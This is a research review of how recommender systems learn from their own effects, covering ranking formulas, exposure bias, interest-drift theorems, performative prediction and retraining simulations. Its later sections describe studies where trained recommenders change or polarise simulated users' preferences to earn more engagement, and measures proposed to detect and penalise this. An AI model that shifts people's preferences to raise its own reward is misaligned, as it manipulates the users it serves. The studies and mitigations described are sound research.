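# Recommender systems that learn from their own effects: long-run harm to communities and how it is measured

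## How a recommender learns from what it has already shown

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what a service shows each user, such as posts, videos, songs, accounts to follow and groups to join. These systems choose what appears in Facebook's Feed, the For You timeline on X (formerly Twitter) and YouTube's suggested videos. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), recommended material now makes up the overwhelming majority of what people consume on online platforms.

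A recommender records how people respond to what it shows them, and engineers retrain it on those records. Its training data therefore depend partly on its own earlier recommendations. This feedback loop is often what makes a feed useful, because someone who watches cooking videos gets more of them. Over years, and across hundreds of millions of people, it might also change what users want, what other people post, and how groups living side by side treat each other. Researchers disagree about how much these changes have happened. Part of the disagreement is about measurement, since the effects may build up slowly and may affect people who have never opened the app.

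### From candidates to a feed

No platform can score every available post each time someone opens an app, so the software first selects a smaller set of candidates. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's published code back from the finished timeline to the components that produce it. When a user opens For You, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. Models score each candidate. Filters, some applied before scoring and some after, remove posts that are unsafe, too old or already seen, and a last step mixes the remaining posts with advertisements. Meta describes Facebook's Feed similarly, except that Feed starts with recent posts from a user's friends, Pages and Groups and adds posts from elsewhere near the end.

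Finding promising posts by strangers takes some arithmetic. X (2026), in the documentation of its code, describes two neural networks, one of which turns a user's history into a list of numbers while the other does the same for every post. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single figure for how well they match:

s(u, i) = p_u · q_i

Here p_u is the user's list and q_i is the item's. If a user's list is (0.9, −0.2) and a film's is (0.8, 0.1), the match score is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70. The items with the highest scores become candidates. De Pasquale and colleagues trace the formula to the film recommenders of the late 2000s, whose lists typically had 20 to 100 entries. An entry might end up tracking something like comedy against drama, but nobody assigns it that meaning. Training sets the numbers to fit past behaviour as closely as possible.

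A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate. These actions, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or spending time watching, are called engagement. X's model predicts fifteen actions, including negative ones such as blocking the author or reporting the post. Meta runs over 100 prediction models on thousands of signals. Even so, Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that the most important predictors are often simple: how often this user engaged with similar posts before, and how often other users engaged with this one.

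A ranking function combines the predictions into one score per post. X's is mostly a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes estimating the probabilities, which is forecasting, from choosing the weights, which is a judgment by the platform. In the weights that X published in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. With these weights, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.100 + 0.027 = 0.127. A post with a 2% chance of each scores 0.010 + 0.270 = 0.280 and ranks above it, although it is only a tenth as likely to be liked.

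X's weights change over time. The set it published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0 and counted copying a link to a post forty times as much as liking it, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Actions such as blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. Outsiders may still be unable to reproduce X's system from what it publishes. In the 2025 version of the code, Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release leaves out.

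According to Cunningham, company leaders care most about long-run retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, which platforms usually measure as daily or monthly active users. Leaders would give up a good deal of engagement for better retention. But individual teams often work to engagement targets, because engagement is easier to measure and most changes to ranking move it in the same direction as retention.

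### What the log leaves out

After showing a feed, the platform logs which items appeared and what the user did with each. These responses are the training signal for the next version of the model. X now relies almost entirely on this signal. Its engineers have removed the hand-built measures of relevance that earlier versions used, and the model infers relevance from each user's engagement history.

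A recommender's log records responses only to posts the system chose to show, so it is not a random sample of users' tastes. If a user has never clicked on a post about beekeeping, they may dislike beekeeping, or the system may never have shown them one. De Pasquale and colleagues call this exposure bias and list other distortions. Items near the top of a list get attention regardless of their merit. Users choose what to respond to, so their responses are a skewed sample of their opinions, even of the items they saw, and some of those responses are influenced by other people's. A response also does not imply approval, since people engage with posts that enrage them.

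A post that usually appears beside very popular ones gets fewer clicks than it would beside less popular ones. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) lists this effect as another source of exposure bias. The paper considers a model resistant to exposure bias only if its final ranking would be the same whatever items the system had shown along the way.

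Retraining carries these distortions forward. Popular items get more exposure and collect more clicks, so the next model rates them as more relevant. Users whose preferences the model predicts poorly get worse recommendations, engage less and leave less data, so the next model predicts their preferences poorly too. Some quit, and the log then gains no new data about them. Testing on logged data may not expose the problem. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that responses to recommended items also enter the data engineers use to evaluate a model. A model that repeats earlier recommendations can then look accurate, because those recommendations determined which responses are in the test data.

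Engineers can weaken the feedback loop by filling some places in the feed with items picked at random, or with items for which the model's predictions are uncertain. This adds information the log would otherwise lack, but it also tends to reduce engagement in the short term.

### Shown, engaged with, thought, produced

*From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) adds the user's mind to the loop between a system and its records. It describes a cycle linking what users are shown, what they engage with, and what they think. A user engages more with some types of content, so a recommender that aims at least partly at engagement shows more of them. Seeing more of them shifts the user's beliefs or preferences, which makes the user's next choices even more selective.

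The algorithm determines only the link from engagement to display. The other two links, how seeing something changes a person's mind and how that change affects their behaviour, depend on human psychology and the rest of society, and a platform's engineers have much less control over them. In 2023, Stray and colleagues thought that all three links probably exist in some form, with effects that may be small and may depend on context. They could not find a study of a live recommender that measured all three on the same scale.

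One proposed study would examine a video platform suspected of pushing people towards violent extremism. Researchers would build a classifier that rates how extreme each video is. They would record how likely users are to watch at least two minutes of an extreme video when offered one, average the extremity of the recommended videos, and measure sympathy for violence with a questionnaire. They would then test the three links in three experiments on real users, each lasting perhaps six months.

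The cycle also includes a fourth quantity, what is produced. A recommender can choose only from the items that people and organisations make, and these producers track how their items perform and may change what they make in response. Stray and colleagues mention this as a second-order effect, while De Pasquale and colleagues model creators, users and the recommender as three coupled systems. One of Meta's prediction models estimates how likely a user's interactions with a Page's post are to encourage the Page's administrator to share more. Four days after X's August 2026 weights came out, Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relayed advice on how to work within them. How much producers adapt has to be measured, but a model of the loop that holds supply fixed assumes they don't adapt at all.

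Public debate mostly uses other terms, such as "echo chamber", which Cass Sunstein popularised in 2001, "filter bubble", which Eli Pariser popularised in 2011, and "rabbit hole", which has circulated online since at least the mid-1990s. Stray and colleagues collected definitions of "filter bubble" and found that they describe different things. Pariser meant "a unique universe of information for each of us". A later author meant a group of people who choose to talk mainly among themselves, which requires no algorithm. Another team meant any fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations. Researchers have also measured it differently. One study used the share of news visits that went to sites of the opposite political slant over four weeks, and another used the average slant of the videos YouTube suggested. Findings based on such different definitions cannot confirm or refute each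 other. For example, someone who reads a conservative newspaper every morning but whose YouTube suggestions lean hard to the left is inside a bubble by the YouTube measure and outside it by the other.

The vocabulary of loops is more useful here because researchers who use it have to specify which link they are testing and show that people's thinking changed. Many studies of filter bubbles establish only that a feed is narrow, which is less concerning if the reader's thinking stays the same. Loops can also level off. Trilling (2024), in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, observes that the usual account of filter bubbles, taken literally, implies that everyone would be fully radicalised within a short time, which has not happened. Some loops correct themselves because readers who are bored by too much of the same content click on something else, and the system then reduces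 the repetition.

### A one-point difference, compounded

A small calculation shows how far the loop can go with nobody's mind changing at all. Imagine a town whose feed carries two kinds of post, news of the town council and quarrels between neighbours. People click on 10% of the council posts they see and 11% of the quarrel posts. Each kind starts with half the feed, and each week the system gives out space in proportion to the previous week's clicks. If quarrel posts have a share s this week, next week they have

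s′ = 0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s))

The ratio of quarrel posts to council posts therefore grows by a tenth every week, like a debt at 10% interest.

| Weeks elapsed | Quarrel posts' share of the feed | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.50% |
| 2 | 54.8% | 10.55% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 10.72% |
| 26 | 92.3% | 10.92% |
| 52 | 99.3% | 10.99% |

After a year, council news has almost disappeared from the feed, though the townspeople like it almost as much as what replaced it. The click rate, which a company would be watching, has risen by half a percentage point. After two weeks, about as long as platforms usually test a change before release, it had moved by only a twentieth of a point and the feed still looked balanced. Now suppose there is another kind of post, such as notices of local jobs, that people would click 15% of the time but that starts with no space in the feed. Because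 these notices can't get any clicks, they get no space the following week either, and so they never appear.

Real feeds can favour quarrel posts more or less than in this calculation. A system that ranked posts strictly by score would put quarrel posts at the top immediately. But X lowers the scores of posts from an author who has already appeared, Meta avoids long runs from one Page or Group, and people get bored, all of which can limit the quarrel posts' share. Suppose boredom lowers their click rate by 0.4 percentage points for every ten points of the feed they gain beyond half. At 75% of the feed, their click rate has dropped to 10%, the same as council news, and the shares stop changing. The outcome depends on how strong these limits are, which differs between platforms and is seldom public. The example also assumes that people's tastes stay constant, whereas formal models let them change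 with exposure.

### Harm to a community

A community is a group of people who share a place, an identity or an online space, including members who do not use the platform. A recommender can harm a single user by keeping them from sleeping or worsening an eating disorder. Harm to a community is damage to something its members share, such as trust between ethnic or religious groups, a supply of accurate local news, a fair election or safety from attack. Adding up individual users' satisfaction will not reveal this damage. Everyone in the imaginary town may be slightly happier with the feed at the end of the year than at the start, even though nobody has heard that the council is about to close the clinic.

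The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their services. According to Bekavac and Mayer, these risks include effects on civic discourse, elections, public health, minors and fundamental rights, and the Act lists the design of recommender systems as a factor in them.

A recommender can harm a community by changing its users. A preference shift is a change in what someone wants or believes that is caused by what the system showed them, and such changes affect how people vote and treat their neighbours. Even a tiny average shift may matter. Stray and colleagues suggest that media effects may be small for most people and much larger for a few, or may come from themes repeated over a long time. A few people moved to violence are enough to terrorise a district. Opinions also spread between people,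 so showing each user a more varied feed may achieve little where people talk mainly to those who already agree with them.

A recommender can also change what gets published. If stories about quarrels attract readers and stories about council meetings do not, the local paper may stop sending a reporter to the council. Everyone then has less to read about it, including residents whose own tastes never changed and those who use a chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Surveys of users' attitudes would miss this loss. To find it, researchers can compare what people and organisations publish before and after a change in ranking.

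In the remaining route, harm reaches people who never saw the feed. A rumour about a minority can end in an attack on a family without a phone, and a child can catch measles from a classmate whose parents read online that the vaccine was dangerous. Platform logs contain no responses from these victims, because the system never showed them anything. Researchers also cannot simply infer the injuries from what users watched. Stray and colleagues list inferring effects on society from effects on individuals among the recurring faults of existing research. Researchers have to compare places where more and fewer people use the platform, or reconstruct step by step how particular events happened.

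## Mathematical models of the loop between system and user

In the example of the town's feed, tastes stayed constant while the mix of posts changed. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let tastes change too. Their model has one user and a set of items, where an item can be a single video or a whole category such as cooking. The user's interest in item a at step t is a number μ_t(a), positive if they like it and negative if they don't. At each step the system shows a few items and the user clicks on some of them. The system then updates its estimates, and the user's interest in the items shown changes. Typically, clicking on an item slightly raises the user's interest in it, and passing over it slightly lowers that interest.

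### When interest runs away

How far can interest travel from where it started? Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests weakly degenerate if their distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit, even if they come back in between. Interests are strongly degenerate if the distance grows without limit and never comes back. In symbols, both with probability 1:

weak: limsup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞  strong: lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞

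The paper's two theorems concern a single item that the system keeps showing forever, which takes the recommender's choices out of the picture. Each exposure adds a partly random step, μ_{t+1} = μ_t + f(μ_t, ξ_t), where ξ_t is the random part. Let F(μ, 0) be the probability that the step from μ is not upward. Weak degeneracy follows if F is continuous there and some threshold m exists such that

F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ m, and F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ m

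The condition is that interest above the threshold always has some chance of rising, and interest below it always has some chance of falling. Even an interest that moved up or down on the toss of a fair coin would meet it, without any reinforcement, so weak degeneracy by itself is little evidence of feedback.

The second theorem assumes more than the first. No step may be larger than some constant c, and the average step must exceed some ε > 0 once interest is high enough and be below −ε once interest is low enough. This means that someone who already likes the item a lot must, on average, like it more each time they see it. Under these conditions, μ_t goes to +∞ or −∞ with probability 1. The coin toss doesn't meet the condition on the average step because its average step is zero. Jiang and colleagues prove what follows from these assumptions, but they have no data on whether real users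 satisfy them.

The simplest case is linear, with a growth rate k and a constant push b:

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b, so μ_t = (μ_0 + b/k)(1 + k)^t − b/k

The paper's simulation turns interest, μ, into a click probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). In an example with k = 0.01, b = 0 and a starting interest of 0.1, the click probability starts at about 0.525.

| Exposures | Interest | Click probability |
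|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 14 | 0.11 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 57% |
| 200 | 0.73 | 68% |
| 365 | 3.78 | 98% |

A second person who starts at −0.1 would click 48% of the time at first and 2% of the time after 365 exposures. Both people start with similar, nearly neutral preferences. In a two-week test with one exposure a day, the first person's click probability would rise by less than half a percentage point.

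The result depends on the sign of k. If k is −0.01 instead, interest shrinks from 0.1 to 0.003 over the same 365 exposures. For any k between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, however often the item appears.

### Accuracy, exploration and new items

In this model the recommender controls only how often an item appears, not how the user reacts to it. A greedy recommender always shows the items with the highest estimated interest, and Jiang and colleagues call one with perfect estimates an oracle. Under the surfacing assumption, the items in which the user's interest grows fastest eventually reach the top of the user's list. From then on, the oracle fills the feed with exactly those items, and no other way of filling it would drive interests to extremes faster. A less accurate recommender gives some places to items in which interest grows slowly or not at all.

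In the paper's simulation, the system chose five items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps, and each item had its own step size δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. The oracle drove interests away from their starting point faster than Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound (UCB), two standard learning algorithms that mix favourites with items they are unsure about. Random recommendations did so most slowly. Under every method except the random one, the feed soon narrowed to about five items. The paper's further claim that interest in every item must go to plus or minus infinity in this set-up is too strong, because this happens only for items with a positive δ. About half the items have a negative δ, so a click on one of them lowers interest in it, which pulls that interest back towards zero.

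Random exploration usually slows the drift because it spreads the same number of exposures over more items. But when Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the oracle's estimates, the drift sped up. Without noise, the oracle can keep recommending whatever the user liked at the start, including items in which the user's interest grows slowly. With a little noise, it also recommends other items, and then keeps recommending any in which interest grows faster. More noise spread the exposures over many items, which slowed the drift.

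A growing pool of items helps because the theorems apply only to an item that the system shows infinitely often. With a fixed pool, there must be at least one such item. If new items arrive as fast as the system fills recommendation slots, it can limit how often it shows any of them. In the simulation, random recommendations and UCB stopped the drift even when the pool grew more slowly, while Thompson sampling stopped it only at the full rate. The oracle never stopped it because it kept showing the items it ranked highest. An item in this model can be a category, so the new posts that large platforms constantly receive do not necessarily enlarge the pool. A thousand new videos about one conspiracy theory count as a single item if the user's growing taste is for the theory itself.

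Researchers at Facebook reached a similar result in *A Framework for Understanding Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), using match scores of the kind that real recommenders compute. If users drift even slightly towards what they already like, and nobody intervenes, their preferences never settle. The researchers also tried interrupting this loop on a large video service by ranking borderline nudity lower for people who had been seeing a lot of it. Overall engagement rose by 2%.

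### Retraining until the model stops changing

Jiang and colleagues model how the user changes, while a separate line of theory examines how the model changes as engineers retrain it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, a recommender gives a high rank to items it predicts people will click, which makes clicks more likely.

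Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result from deploying it. With ℓ as the measure of prediction error, the model's performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining minimises a different quantity. It treats the data produced by the last model, D(θ_t), as fixed and finds the θ_{t+1} with the lowest error on them. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

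Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ is a minimum for how sharply the error curves upward around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, if an outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, retraining alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0.

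One of the paper's examples, a biased coin, can be adapted to clicks. Suppose a user would click on 70% of cooking videos without any model's influence, and that this rate rises by 0.2 percentage points for every point by which the model's prediction exceeds 50%. The first model, trained on data from before any model was deployed, predicts 70%. Deploying it raises the actual rate to 74%. The next model predicts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where prediction and behaviour agree.

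But the stable point does not give the platform its lowest possible error. If the platform predicted 83.3% for cooking and 16.7% for sport, the true rates would be 76.7% and 23.3%. The predictions would not match the true rates, but their average squared error would be 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point, because the user would be more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable point and the lowest-error point are close together when ε is small. Neither is necessarily good for the user, since prediction error doesn't measure whether someone is better off watching more cooking videos.

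A stable point can also be much worse than this. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that it is always possible to find predictions that influence people and still match what they then do, but that such predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a service might predict a 50% click rate for every item and so show everyone the same jumble, and people might respond by clicking at random half the time. Retraining would confirm the model every time, although another model might have brought out clear differences between users.

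Recommenders may have a strong influence on clicks, in which case the 2020 condition fails. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes up this case. He supposes that the time people spend watching a video is αf* + βf, where f* is something that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality, and f is the model's own prediction, which matters because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If engineers add a penalty δ on large predictions, retraining gives

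f_{t+1} = (αf* + βf_t)/(1 + δ)

which converges whenever |β| < 1 + δ. The limit is αf*/(1 + δ − β), a rescaled copy of quality. However strong the influence, a large enough penalty produces a model that ranks videos by quality.

This result shows that the loop need not spiral, but videos are ranked by quality only if β is the same for all of them. Hardt also works out the case where β differs. Without a penalty and with α = 1, a video of quality 1 with β = 0.8 ends with a prediction of 5, while a video of quality 2 with β = 0.2 ends with 2.5. The lower-quality video ranks first because it gains more from prominence. Quality here means only what keeps people watching apart from prominence, which can differ from what they would choose on reflection.

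Other recent work reaches stability under even weaker conditions, which suggests that it is not hard to achieve in theory. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously from new data converge to stability no matter how the model affects the data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for stable mixtures, in which the platform picks a model at random from a set, while deploying as few new models as possible, since deployment often costs far more than collecting data.

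This theory has a larger gap when applied to a platform that runs for years. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, so their users carry nothing over from earlier models, although what people carry over matters most for harm to a community. In Jiang and colleagues' model, users carry everything over, and the changes in their interests would remain if the recommender were withdrawn. Hardt allows users' response to change over time, and finds that the results of retraining can then stop depending on the starting point without ever settling.

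### When a system gains by changing its users

Jiang and colleagues' simulation included a fifth recommender, the "optimal oracle". The ordinary oracle ranks items by how much the user likes them now, and interests drift as a by-product. The optimal oracle ranks items by δ, the amount a click will increase the user's interest. It drove interests to extremes faster than the other four recommenders. It gives up some clicks at first but collects the most in the long run, so a long-horizon objective rewards this drift.

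*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how a system might move from the first situation to the second without anyone intending it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, either by changing what they want or by changing who stays. For example, an outlet that runs inflammatory stories may lose its moderate readers, and the predictions then get more accurate because those readers were harder to predict.

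According to Krueger and colleagues, an incentive can be present in a situation but hidden from an algorithm, meaning that the algorithm does not respond to it. They tested this with a simple game in which a program can take half a point each round or give it up, and giving it up adds a full point in the next round. They trained the programs to maximize only the current round's score, so a program that worked as intended would always take the half point. Ordinary training usually produced this behaviour. They then added an outer layer that trained many copies in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs that happened to give up the half point scored well later, so the outer layer copied them, and the population often came to give up the half point even though the scoring of each round had not changed.

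Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article raises interest in its topic and users who like what they see come back more often. With the outer layer of training, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests moved faster and further. The researchers built this drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method can increase it. They also tested a remedy that moves each copy of the model between separate groups of users so that it can't benefit from changes it has caused. The remedy worked in the small tests but failed in the news simulation. The results are relevant to platforms because a company that tries several versions of a ranking model and keeps those with the best retention is also adding an outer layer of selection, over a longer time horizon than the models' own training.

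Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise the total of present and future rewards. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define user tampering as learnable if recommendations can alter a user's hidden preferences in a way that increases later rewards. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend through the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This second definition gives a precise test of whether an objective rewards preference drift, but the comparison world can only be simulated.

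The simulation has five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, who each receive 30 political articles. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan more likely to click on articles from their own side, a rule based on field studies of polarisation. The trained system used roughly the first quarter of the articles to identify which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist, whom the rule did not affect, got centrist articles.

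A simple alternative, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the source that had done best, earned about as much reward. Polarising people therefore brought the system hardly any extra reward, yet training repeatedly produced a policy that did so. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that this demonstrates a possibility in a highly simplified setting. The learning algorithm was basic, and there was only one way of influencing users for the system to discover.

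Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking, before a recommender is released, whether it would shift users' preferences. They train a model on past records of what users saw and chose to predict how preferences would develop under the new recommender. They then compare the predicted preferences with those users started with and those they would have developed under random recommendations. During training, a penalty discourages the recommender from moving preferences far from either. The table gives the value of what simulated users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

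| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but from users whose preferences it had changed. Judged by their original preferences, what those users chose had no value. The short-horizon system also changed users' preferences, though less, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it. The penalised system was trained to score well in the last two columns, so its high scores there are less informative than its drop in engagement. That drop was about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon system, which Carroll and colleagues call slight. They also chose an environment that rewards manipulation, and they note that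 not every real setting will do so.

The reference point is hard to choose. Random recommendations also shift people's preferences, as in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, so the designer has to decide whether to call that effect "natural". *Constructive Alignment* (2026) turns the penalty into a budget that limits how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step. It also measures the shift against a baseline policy that someone has to choose.

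When a live platform ranks by predicted short-term engagement, any change this causes in its users is a by-product. In other live systems, the change is part of the objective. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), for example, describes work at Spotify on recommendations that build listening habits over months. A listener may be glad of a new habit, but the objective rewards the system for forming it.

### Limits, anchors and neighbours

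An obvious weakness of Jiang and colleagues' model is that interests grow to infinity. They show that the theorems still hold if interest has to stay between two limits, provided that degeneracy then means approaching a limit, as when a click probability gradually rises from 52% towards 100%.

An anchor makes more difference than a limit. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), opinions lie between −1 and 1, and each user has an innate opinion x₀ that keeps pulling them back. If the recommended content sits at u₀, the opinion of a user who doesn't resist settles at

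ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀

where η is the strength of the anchor. With η = 0.7, someone who starts at 0.1 and keeps seeing content at the extreme of 1 ends at 0.37. They have moved noticeably and then stopped. Users who gradually cut back their use drift all the way home. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends this to people in a social network who skip some recommendations in order to limit how far their opinions move.

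Jiang and colleagues also treat items as independent and study a single user, and they acknowledge both as limitations. When items are independent, a strong interest in one topic neither takes time from another nor spreads to a related one. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, users hold opinions on several linked topics, influence their neighbours, and have inner beliefs that anchor their opinions. Without a recommender, these opinions settle. The paper then adds a recommender that plans over an infinite horizon and gets engagement when its recommendations align with users' opinions. Engagement is highest when strong content matches a strong opinion.

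The outcome depends on the weights in the recommender's objective. Let e be the weight on engagement, p the penalty on extreme opinions, d the penalty on moving people from where they would have settled, c the penalty on recommendations far from a user's current view, and x the penalty on strong recommendations. If everyone has the same weights, the simplest case is sure to be well behaved when

d + p + c > (e + 2c)² / 4(x + c)

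With c = x = 1 and e = 2, the penalties d and p have to add up to more than 1. Doubling e to 4 raises this threshold to 3.5. Below the threshold, opinions may grow without limit, or there may be no best policy. Friends and firm beliefs don't prevent this, partly because the model doesn't limit how extreme a recommendation can be, whereas a real platform can only show what somebody has posted.

In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions*, Davidson and Ye (2025) ran many randomised simulations of larger populations. They found that some starting distributions of opinion polarise much more easily than others, and that content taking many of the possible stances hardly changed opinions. Content that went viral reduced polarisation. De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 people over 30 steps and found that occasional recommendations at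 odds with a user's opinion kept opinions fluctuating around the middle. In Jiang and colleagues' model, random exposure typically only slows the drift. These two results differ because the modellers make different assumptions about whether contrary content pulls people back or pushes them further in the direction they were already going.

Influences from outside the platform can reverse the result. In the linear example, each exposure raised interest by 1%. Suppose that between exposures the user's job, family and other reading reduce that interest by 2%. Interest then falls by about 1% per exposure and has almost vanished after a year. If the outside influences reduce it by only 0.5%, interest still grows about sixfold over the year. These influences may be weaker for someone who has lost a job or moved to a new town than for their neighbours, so the same feed could have little effect on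 most of a community but greatly increase the interest of a few members.

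## Simulations of repeated retraining

The theorems in the previous section cover a single user, or recommenders simple enough to write down in a line or two. In a simulation, a researcher can take the kind of algorithm that real services use, give it hundreds or thousands of artificial users, and retrain it on their choices over many rounds.

### How to build the loop

In most recent simulations, researchers train a recommender on real records of purchases, plays or film ratings. They then decide how an artificial user picks an item, and how often that user takes a recommendation instead of choosing independently (the acceptance rate). They add every pick to the records. After a fixed interval, such as a simulated month, they retrain the recommender on the enlarged records and start the next round.

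Many researchers measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items have equal shares and approaches 1 if one item has nearly everything. It can measure the variety in one person's choices, where a lower value means more even choices, or the collective concentration of total sales across all items. To compare two people, researchers often divide the number of items both have chosen by the number at least one has chosen. If two people have each chosen ten items and five are the same, their score is 5/15, or 0.33.

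Each user's choices can become more varied while users as a group become more alike. If a shop persuades every customer to add the same three bestsellers to their usual purchases, each customer buys a wider range of things, but sales concentrate on three products and customers' purchases become more similar. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, therefore measure filter bubbles by dividing the variation between users' average tastes by the average variation within each user's choices. In their simulations, recommenders based on past consumption reduced the differences between users and left the variety within each user's choices about the same. By this measure, filter bubbles weakened, but only because everyone moved towards the same blockbusters.

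### More alike, without better choices

Much of this work goes back to *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017). Its data are entirely simulated, with 100 users whose tastes are fixed and ten new items added in every round. Each user picks the item with the highest score, which is the item's value to them, as they judge it almost correctly, multiplied by n^(−0.8) for the nth place in the list. An item in tenth place must seem more than six times as valuable as the item in first place to be picked over it.

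People with similar tastes ought to choose similar things, so Chaney and colleagues compared each algorithm with an "ideal" recommender that knows everyone's true tastes. When they trained an algorithm only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, and then the difference faded. When they retrained it in each of 90 rounds, every algorithm except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal one did. This extra similarity kept growing, but users did not get correspondingly more value from the items they chose. Those who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had converged most with their nearest neighbour's. Tastes never change in this simulation, so the convergence comes entirely from what the system showed users.

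Part of the result depends on how researchers pair users to measure their similarity. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the algorithm currently rated as most similar. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, reproduced the simulation but at first paired users by their true tastes, a difference of one line in hundreds of lines of code. With this pairing, two of the algorithms made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. Both ways of pairing are reasonable, but an algorithm gives similar recommendations to people it rates as similar, so pairing by its ratings selects the people most likely to converge. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids this problem, and again every algorithm except the random recommender made users more alike than the ideal recommender did.

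### Variety on one date and over time

Some studies find that recommenders increase the variety of what each person consumes but reduce the variety across all users, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Others find that individual variety falls too. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the paradox comes largely from comparing outcomes on a single date.

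Barlacchi and colleagues used purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers across 1,448 kinds of product, and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm across 9,254 artists. They followed six months of real data with 24 simulated months, retraining at the end of each simulated month. The artificial users were active on the same days as the real ones and chose the same number of items. When they accepted a recommendation, they picked from a list of 20, favouring items with higher scores. Otherwise they picked from a set of 40% currently popular items, 40% personal favourites and 20% unfamiliar items. The researchers ran eight algorithms at acceptance rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%.

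| Measure | Full acceptance compared with none, after 24 months | Change from month to month |
|---|---|---|
| Individual variety, Amazon | Similar or slightly higher | Falls steadily |
| Individual variety, Last.fm | Much higher | Falls, then levels off |
| Collective concentration, Amazon | Higher under most algorithms | Rises, then slows |
| Collective concentration, Last.fm | Little change | Rises, then slows |
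| Similarity between users, Amazon | More than doubles under three algorithms | Rises, then slows |
| Similarity between users, Last.fm | At most about 15% higher | Almost flat |

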